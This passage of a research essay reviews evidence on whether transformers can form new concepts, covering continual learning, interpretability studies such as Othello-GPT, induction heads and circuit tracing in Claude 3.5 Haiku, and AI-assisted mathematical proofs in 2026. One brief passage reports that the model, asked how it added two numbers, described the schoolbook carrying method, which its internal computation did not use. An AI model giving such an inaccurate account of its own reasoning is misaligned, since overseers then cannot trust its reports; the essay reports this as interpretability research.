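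*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) comes closer to Byrnes's experiment, because its model saw examples of the new subject. Talkie has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. The researchers showed such models a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some of the problems, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests it had some grasp of inverse operations.

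The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. Levine and colleagues don't consider the ability notable yet. A few sample programs explain much less than a textbook would, so the experiment doesn't show how well talkie could learn from a proper course.

These models have other handicaps that make their failures hard to interpret. Scanning old books introduces errors into the training text. In one comparison, text from conventional scanning software was 30% as useful for training as the same text typed by people, and 70% as useful after automatic cleaning. The models also have less text to train on. *GPT-1905*, whose training text ends just before Einstein's first paper on relativity, trained on about 40 billion tokens, compared with trillions for a modern model. Their successes need checking too, because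 text from after the cutoff date can slip into the training data. Talkie, for example, has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

An experiment with arithmetic avoids most of these problems. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained GPT-style transformers to add and subtract two to four single-digit numbers, as in 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They left out every problem that had zero among its numbers or as its answer, so the models saw the digit 0 only at the end of answers such as 10. None of the models could then solve problems with zero, not even the models that had first learned English.

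The researchers next mixed some problems containing zero into the 10,000 training examples. With 64 of these problems, a model that had first learned English solved more than 60% of new problems containing zero, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. A model that hadn't learned English needed about twice as many. Zero was harder than most other digits. When the researchers instead left out a digit from the middle of the range, the models did better, perhaps because they could treat it like its neighbors.

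The models were small and answered without writing out their working, and nobody explained zero to them, so the result doesn't settle what a large model could learn from a textbook. But it fits Byrnes's emphasis on weights, since the models learned to use zero only when training included it.

### Writing experience into the weights

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the weights after release. But training on new material can overwrite what the network knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training can also be slow. In a method called context distillation, a model answers questions with a document in its context window, and developers then train a copy to give the same answers without the document. This can take minutes for a single document.

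Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to predict the result in one step. It reads the document and produces an adapter, a small correction to the model's weight matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, $B$ has only a few columns, and $A$ has only a few rows. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ has eight columns, and $A$ has eight rows, the correction takes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter was ready in less than a second. On a reading test, the adapted model's score without the passage was 82.5% of the original model's score with it.

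*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to a model with 284 billion weights. With adapters made from documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the documents' tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapters. Both results are mostly about recall. An adapter that stores a textbook's sentences wouldn't necessarily let the model reason with the textbook's concepts.

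*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and finds that none is best at everything. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved quickly on financial questions but lost nearly all the gain when it moved on to biology. SDFT, which trains the weights but keeps the model close to its earlier version, finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects tested.

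However, SDFT did badly at learning which facts in Wikipedia had changed. Its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. A form of reinforcement learning handled the changed facts better, but it got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback is mostly noise. In-place test-time training, which adjusts some weights while the model reads and, in this comparison, reset them before the next input, brought no steady improvement.

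Notes did help with chains of tasks in an email program. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, although success was close to zero on ten-step chains. The main comparison used one small model with its reasoning mode off, so larger models may behave differently.

Learning in context and learning in weights may also support each other. Chan proposes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that if a model can tell from its context which task it faces, it can direct changes to the relevant weights and so forget less.

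Whether these remedies count against Byrnes depends partly on what they add to the transformer:

| Remedy | What changes after release | Is it still a GPT-style transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context or written notes | Only the text | Yes, with software to store the notes |
| Further training | The weights | Yes, but a separate training program does the learning |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A small correction to the weights | Yes, but a second network writes the correction |
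| In-place test-time training | Some weights, during reading | The layers are, but they gain a rule for changing themselves |
| Feedback from the top layer to the bottom | Only the activations | No |

Byrnes's argument rules out only the first remedy, because only that one changes neither the network nor its weights. The other remedies are closer to what he expects somebody to invent.

### Learning from experience

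Rich Sutton wants a more thorough change, to agents that keep learning throughout their lives. In a 2025 interview, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has to act, see what happens and learn from the result. He also objected that predicting text gives a model no real goal, and that without a goal there is no way to tell whether an action was right. Reinforcement learning partly answers these objections because it rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts, but developers normally stop it before release.

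Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that longer context windows might be enough for continual learning. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a group of human geniuses spends the equivalent of 100 years sealed in a data center with a virtual world to live in. He thinks they would come out with entirely new sciences, and he doesn't believe that language models with fixed weights could do this, however long their context windows were.

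The models in the data center could also train their successors on what they had worked out. Byrnes accepts that this would be real continual learning, because it changes the weights. He doubts that it would produce useful new concepts, but his argument about frozen networks doesn't apply to it.

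## What has been found inside trained models

It is hard to tell from a network's answers how it produced them, so arguments about whether networks lack an ability often depend on what training could or couldn't have produced. Researchers can also examine a transformer directly. They can read every activation and change any of them while it runs, which nobody can do with a brain. If they find a working mechanism for an ability in a trained transformer, then transformers can implement that ability, and training has produced it at least once.

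A simple goal can lead to complicated machinery, as evolution shows. It selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Keller and Eisenmann use this comparison to answer some critics who expect little from this search because predicting the next token is such a simple goal. Researchers still have to examine a network to learn whether training produced complicated machinery in it.

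### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself alone. A linear probe computes

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the activation vector at one layer and position, and $p$ gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts only $W$. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classifier based on this idea that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

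A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from simpler information, so careful researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and watch the output. They may push the activations in a chosen direction,

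$$x'=x+\alpha w$$

where $w$ is the direction that the probe associates with some answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Or they may replace activations with ones recorded from a different input. This is activation patching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls the gold standard for finding causes, though an expensive one. If the output changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size don't have that effect, the network uses the information. Interventions can mislead too, because a strong enough push may produce behavior that never occurs in normal use.

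### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism in language models is the induction head, which a team at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson studied in detail in 2022. It continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Zorvik Plame", a name that appears nowhere in the training data. When "Zorvik" comes up again, a model with induction heads gives "Plame" a high probability of coming next.

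If each name is one token, this takes two attention heads in different layers. The lower head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Plame" records that "Zorvik" came just before. At the second "Zorvik", the higher head attends to the token after the first "Zorvik", which is "Plame", and copies it. In symbols, the higher head at position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$ with $x_{j-1}=x_i$ and raises the probability of $x_j$.

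Olsson's team removed induction heads from small models, which then lost much of their ability to predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads appeared at about the same point in training as a sudden improvement in that ability.

This refutes the claim that a transformer has no way to use a pattern it encounters for the first time in its input, since one case with a known mechanism is enough. Showing that transformers do this generally would require evidence from many cases. The one-hop task that Altabaa and colleagues used requires exactly what an induction head does, yet most of the designs they trained on short sequences failed the task on longer ones.

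### A board the network never saw

An induction head copies something already in the text. Keeping track of something the text never mentions is harder. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own color, so one move can change squares far away.

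Othello-GPT is an eight-layer GPT trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as "F4", with no board or rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, another copy was trained without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe could then read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues next altered the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on that board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the network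 can't have learned the right moves from examples. On those boards, average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Earlier linear probes had error rates above 20%, which suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation: the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector at each layer changed the network's record of the board about as well as the earlier, more elaborate method.

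They also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. When few squares are left, a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the board still mattered.

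Later experiments suggest that the representation is more abstract than a record of particular tokens. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version in which the names of the squares were scrambled. The directions representing the board in the two versions had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a suitable rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The researchers then gave the network a game in one notation, rotated its activations partway through, and got nearly perfect predictions in the other notation.

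*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained on written Sudoku solutions, except that these models represented the puzzle by the rows, columns and boxes that the rules refer to, instead of cell by cell.

### A faithful map and unreliable routes

People often say that such a network has a world model, an internal representation of the situation that its text describes. The term can mean only that a probe can read the situation from the network's activations, or it can mean that the network's behavior fits one consistent world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested for consistency and found much less of it than ordinary tests suggested.

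Their best-known example is a network that predicts a taxi's turns through Manhattan. The best version, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map looked little like Manhattan, and performance fell sharply when they kept forcing the taxi away from its destination. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper for economists, cites this map when it calls the evidence for generalizable world models "at best mixed".

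In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same network. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the vector for its intersection and adding the vector for another one. In 93% of 200 tests, the network output the turn that led from the new intersection to the goal. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the vector of a random intersection.

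They also found a pair of directions in the activations that encodes which way the destination lies, like a compass. When they removed this pair, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The illegal turns came mostly from the network losing track of where the taxi was. It has to represent 4,516 intersections as directions in vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the directions overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other one is about 48°, whereas perpendicular directions wouldn't interfere. A signal of strength 1 for the right intersection therefore produces about 0.67 for that neighbor, and noise can make the wrong signal stronger. This happened mainly on long trips while the goal was still far away, a situation that training had hardly covered. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout the trip,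 success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, but much of the unreliability remained.

Training data made the greatest difference. For a network trained on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably recognize only 12.7% of intersections, so it did have a poor map. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an Othello network trained on random games passed the consistency tests of Vafa and colleagues, but one trained on championship games didn't. Expert players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, and sensible drivers avoid most of the possible routes. A network trained on their choices can therefore predict well without learning the other positions or routes.

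This is a problem for learning about the world from ordinary text, which records what people found worth writing down. But the limit comes from the data, and the same architecture does much better with other data.

### Intermediate steps and abstract operations

Othello-GPT and the taxi network each learned one small world. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable substitute for its feed-forward layers, with 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which, then tested the resulting diagram by turning features up or down in the original model.

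One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore inferred the state as an intermediate step, before writing any of its answer. It also used a direct association from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step inference.

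Another experiment bears on whether networks have anything like a variable, a place in a computation that different values can fill. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues could change three parts of this task separately:

- When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.
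- When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot".
- When they replaced the features for the language, the answer came out in the new language.

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so the operation doesn't depend on particular words. This kind of abstraction seems to increase with model size. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

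This counts against the view that a network trained on text can only associate words with words. It is weaker evidence that the model can apply a rule to anything, as algebra does, because the swap from "opposite" to "synonym" needed six times the normal activation and all the concepts were familiar. Swapping existing features doesn't test whether a model can build a concept it never had in training, which is Byrnes's question about linear algebra.

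Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after next-token prediction, so the experiments don't show which stage of training produced these mechanisms.

### Planning ahead

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that a language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

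Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the last word and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Injecting them at other positions had no effect. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the features.

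*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning more strictly. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this doesn't meet the definition, because the model doesn't need "Austin" to predict the next word, "is".

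The choice between "a" and "an" is a small case that meets both conditions. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must have "accountant" ready before it can choose "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen examined most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an". Turning off its features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. The models with four and eight billion weights often failed, but turning up the same kind of features made "an" much more likely, so they already had a weak version of the mechanism.

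The same models did less well with couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could get the larger ones to use a new rhyme about 40% of the time by changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. The models therefore planned the rhyme but hardly planned the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning develops "piecemeal", with separate mechanisms for different tasks, and that it develops first for common tasks because they reduce the training loss more.

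Couplets also show that a probe can mislead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models didn't use the rhyme information at the line break, and instead looked back at the last word of the first line when they needed the rhyme. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models had the same plan. The test used just five pairs of prompts, although the difference between the models was large.

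Chess provides an example of looking further ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the transformer in Leela Chess Zero without the search through possible moves that the program normally uses alongside it. In some positions, the network's choice of move depended heavily on activations at the square of a move two turns later. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict that later move 92% of the time.

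Leela's network isn't a GPT-style transformer, though. It takes in the whole board at once, one square per token, and is trained to predict the result of a game and the moves that a search prefers. The look-ahead found in it is evidence that stacked attention layers can look ahead in a single pass, which an opponent of the architecture would have to explain, but it isn't evidence that predicting text leads to the same ability.

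### Bundles of heuristics

A network can also predict well by combining many rules of thumb that each work in a limited range of cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving trained networks new tasks. A network that has learned the laws behind its data should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on those laws.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

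$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted them, they got a different, nonsensical one for each of five groups of solar systems, and three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance at all.

The test is a little unfair in expecting the network to represent a planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's orbit and so does little to help predict it. But that wouldn't explain why the distance disappeared. The training task required only predicting orbits, which Kepler could do without knowing Newton's law, and the network also seems to have stopped somewhere short of that law.

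A network trained on Othello did no better on this test. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on small sets of arbitrary labels for boards and checked whether the networks gave different boards different labels. An untrained transformer scored 0.84 out of 1, while one that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.62. The trained network tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which editing the network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. The network uses that representation to choose moves but doesn't readily use it for other tasks. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the taxi network gave similar vectors to intersections with the same legal turns, and that this made it more reliable because confusing two such intersections often did no harm.

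Vafa and colleagues cite two other studies that examined networks' internal computations and found "bags of heuristics", one in an Othello model and one in arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues give a clear arithmetic example in their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like a memorized table entry, giving a final digit of 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the answer is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

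The model had learned a reusable piece of arithmetic, not a memorized list of sums, though its method differs from the one people learn at school. It applied this arithmetic where addition was needed, even when it wasn't asked to add. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model had to work out the year of a journal's volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

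A model can add two-digit numbers correctly by combining an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit, as long as the estimate is close enough. This is harder with longer numbers, because to add two fifteen-digit numbers this way in one step, the model would need an estimate within about five of a sum that may exceed a quadrillion.

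## What working systems do and fail to do

Most of the networks whose inner workings researchers have studied are small or old, so they are a poor guide to what the best systems can do today. The best systems' results are a better guide, and by late 2026 these include proofs that solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

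$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

The sum converges only if the real part of the complex number $s$ is greater than 1, but the function has just one natural extension to other values. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, the extended function is zero only where the real part of $s$ is ½. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is never off by much more than $\sqrt{x}$.

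On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. There is no readable version. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

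To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you have to supply the number whose double is the sum. If $a=2m$ and $b=2n$, that number is $m+n$, and Lean uses its basic rules to check that $2(m+n)$ equals $a+b$. Every step of a longer proof has to pass the same kind of check. This checking is far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

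The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

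It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to the model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in a simpler area of mathematics and steered the work toward one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months. So the proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. The model must have done nearly all the writing, though, because 17 million lines is more Lean code than people have ever written, as Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

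### Results from a single prompt

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, produced with much less human guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

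In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) compare these successes with the number of problems attempted. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the model got publishable results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

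One of the October results was a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which is a step toward the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x=10^{16}$, that limit is about 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis would lower it to about 100 million.

Another was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of $k$ values, and each condition links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. An example is "$y$ is three more than $x$, counting around a dial with $k$ numbers". If all the conditions can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because you can guess one value and work out the rest. Khot conjectured that it becomes extremely hard if a few conditions have to fail. More precisely, for any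 small $\varepsilon$ there is a $k$ for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

$$\text{at least } 1-\varepsilon \text{ of the conditions can hold}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{at most } \varepsilon \text{ can hold.}$$

Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this implies it is NP-hard, for a range of optimization problems, to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives.

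Proofs of this sort usually rely on a code that spreads a value over many bits, so that a checker can test it by reading only a few. The best-known one, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. For a whole number from 1 to 10, that takes 1,024 bits. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She said the code was neither the long code nor a known shorter one.

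Moshkovitz's remark bears on whether these systems can form new concepts. To use a new code in a proof, the model had to define it, work out its properties and rely on them in the rest of the argument. That comes close to what Byrnes doubted a frozen network could do, although nobody knows how far the construction is from ideas in the training data. Moshkovitz was giving a first impression on the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof. She also complained that it was horribly written and suspected there might be a proof using a more natural code.

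Aaronson's list of favorites includes a way to multiply two $n$-digit numbers in fewer than about $n\log n$ steps. A model found this new algorithm in the same year that the leading models in *Beyond Accuracy* failed to multiply fifteen-digit numbers. Plenty of mathematicians are also bad at mental arithmetic. Failure at a simple calculation is therefore weak evidence about whether a system can do harder kinds of reasoning.

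Scores on prepared problems have risen just as steeply. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

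### Software, forecasts and a simulated body

Mathematics is unusual because a proof can be checked completely, and software comes closest to it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. At ten tokens a line, the original program is more than five million tokens long, too long for a model with a context window of a million tokens to read at once. The system had to keep track of its progress by writing and rereading files. This is good evidence that a system can stay on course through a long task when it has an existing program that shows what the new one should do.

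Forecasting has no such check until the event happens. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

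Elections, wars and markets are the sort of complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can model adequately. The forecasting bots' record supports Rapaport's reply that a machine can match people with a partial model. It doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim, since even a good forecaster is often wrong.

The evidence on embodiment is more modest. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It probably could not have done this without learning something about space, balance or the effects of actions from its training, although a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of a real body.

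### Contaminated tests and faulty ones

A model can score high on a benchmark because it has been exposed to the answers. Landgrebe and Smith make this objection to most of the evidence cited for general abilities, and their best example is SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, a model has to fix real problems in public software, and the software's own tests determine whether it succeeded. Top systems were scoring near 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting the results.

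Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

The two defects push the score in opposite directions. The benchmark has 500 problems, and 59.4% of 138 is 82. If every one of those 82 were impossible to pass fairly, a perfect programmer would score only

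$$\frac{500-82}{500}\approx 84\%.$$

A model that remembered the reference solutions could score higher than a perfect programmer. So when scores are around 80%, a further gain might come from better programming or better recall, and a remaining failure might come from a flaw in the test.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to reduce contamination by using code that isn't public. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference, and we can't tell how much.

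When researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice test questions, some commercial models could guess them, which is hard to do without having seen the test. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting whether a model has trained on test material is consistently reliable. On a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Selecting the best result inflates the score even if nobody cheats. If chance moves each score by about 10 points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average.

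Benchmarks also stop showing whether a new model is better than the last one once models score near the maximum. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years, as Tier 4 of FrontierMath did in 14 months.

New theorems largely escape these objections. A model can't have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no proof to memorize. Its success also doesn't depend on a carelessly written test, since the checkers examine every step. A model can't have memorized the outcomes of future events either, but it can forecast them correctly by luck, which isn't possible with a proof of 17 million lines.

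Lean can still verify the wrong theorem if someone codes the intended one incorrectly, as Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. The Riemann proof doesn't have this problem, because its statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed. OpenAI's October results were more at risk, because as of October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems.

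A new theorem can also rest on someone else's unpublished ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for about 90 years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster said he asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions with the tool and got no answer (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

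OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had looked at the drafts. But *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. There is no proof that it did. Even if the data did help, the model would still have had to turn the ideas into a complete proof that Lean accepts, so contamination would reduce the model's credit for originality more than for reasoning.

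### Which part of the system gets the credit

A GPT-style transformer trained only to predict text didn't produce any of these results. The systems that did were trained further with reinforcement learning and wrote long chains of thought, and some also used tools or large numbers of agents. Three of the best-known cases differ a good deal in what was added.

| Result | What people did | What the machines did |
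|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | An expert guided the search for months | Claude worked with the expert, and Lean checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI's staff heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each, and set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems | About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 more to put the proof into Lean |
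| Most of the October results | Somebody wrote one prompt | One agent used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation |

The figure of 10,000 agents comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work. The October results make it less likely that success generally depends on using so many agents. OpenAI links those results to the same internal model, and a single agent was usually enough.

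Tools can make a model much more reliable without supplying any ideas. Suppose that a model finds a valid proof of some intermediate step in only 1% of its attempts. With a checker to reject the bad attempts, 300 tries will produce a valid proof about 95% of the time. But this works only because the model was already right 1% of the time. If it produced random text, no feasible number of attempts would be likely to yield a valid proof. Lean, a proof checker, can't propose a new code for the Unique Games Conjecture, and neither can the program that passes text between the model and its tools, so the idea must have come from the model unless a person supplied it.

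We don't know exactly what kind of network that model is. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described it as a "Transformer-style model" trained to predict the next token and gave no further details of the architecture. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 also describes a transformer, which chooses among alternative feed-forward networks as gpt-oss does. For the October results, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computation and statistics on the problems attempted, none of which shows how the layers are connected. A company that keeps its design secret could use the name "GPT" for a model with recurrent layers, like Qwen3.5, or one that feeds information back from higher layers to lower ones.

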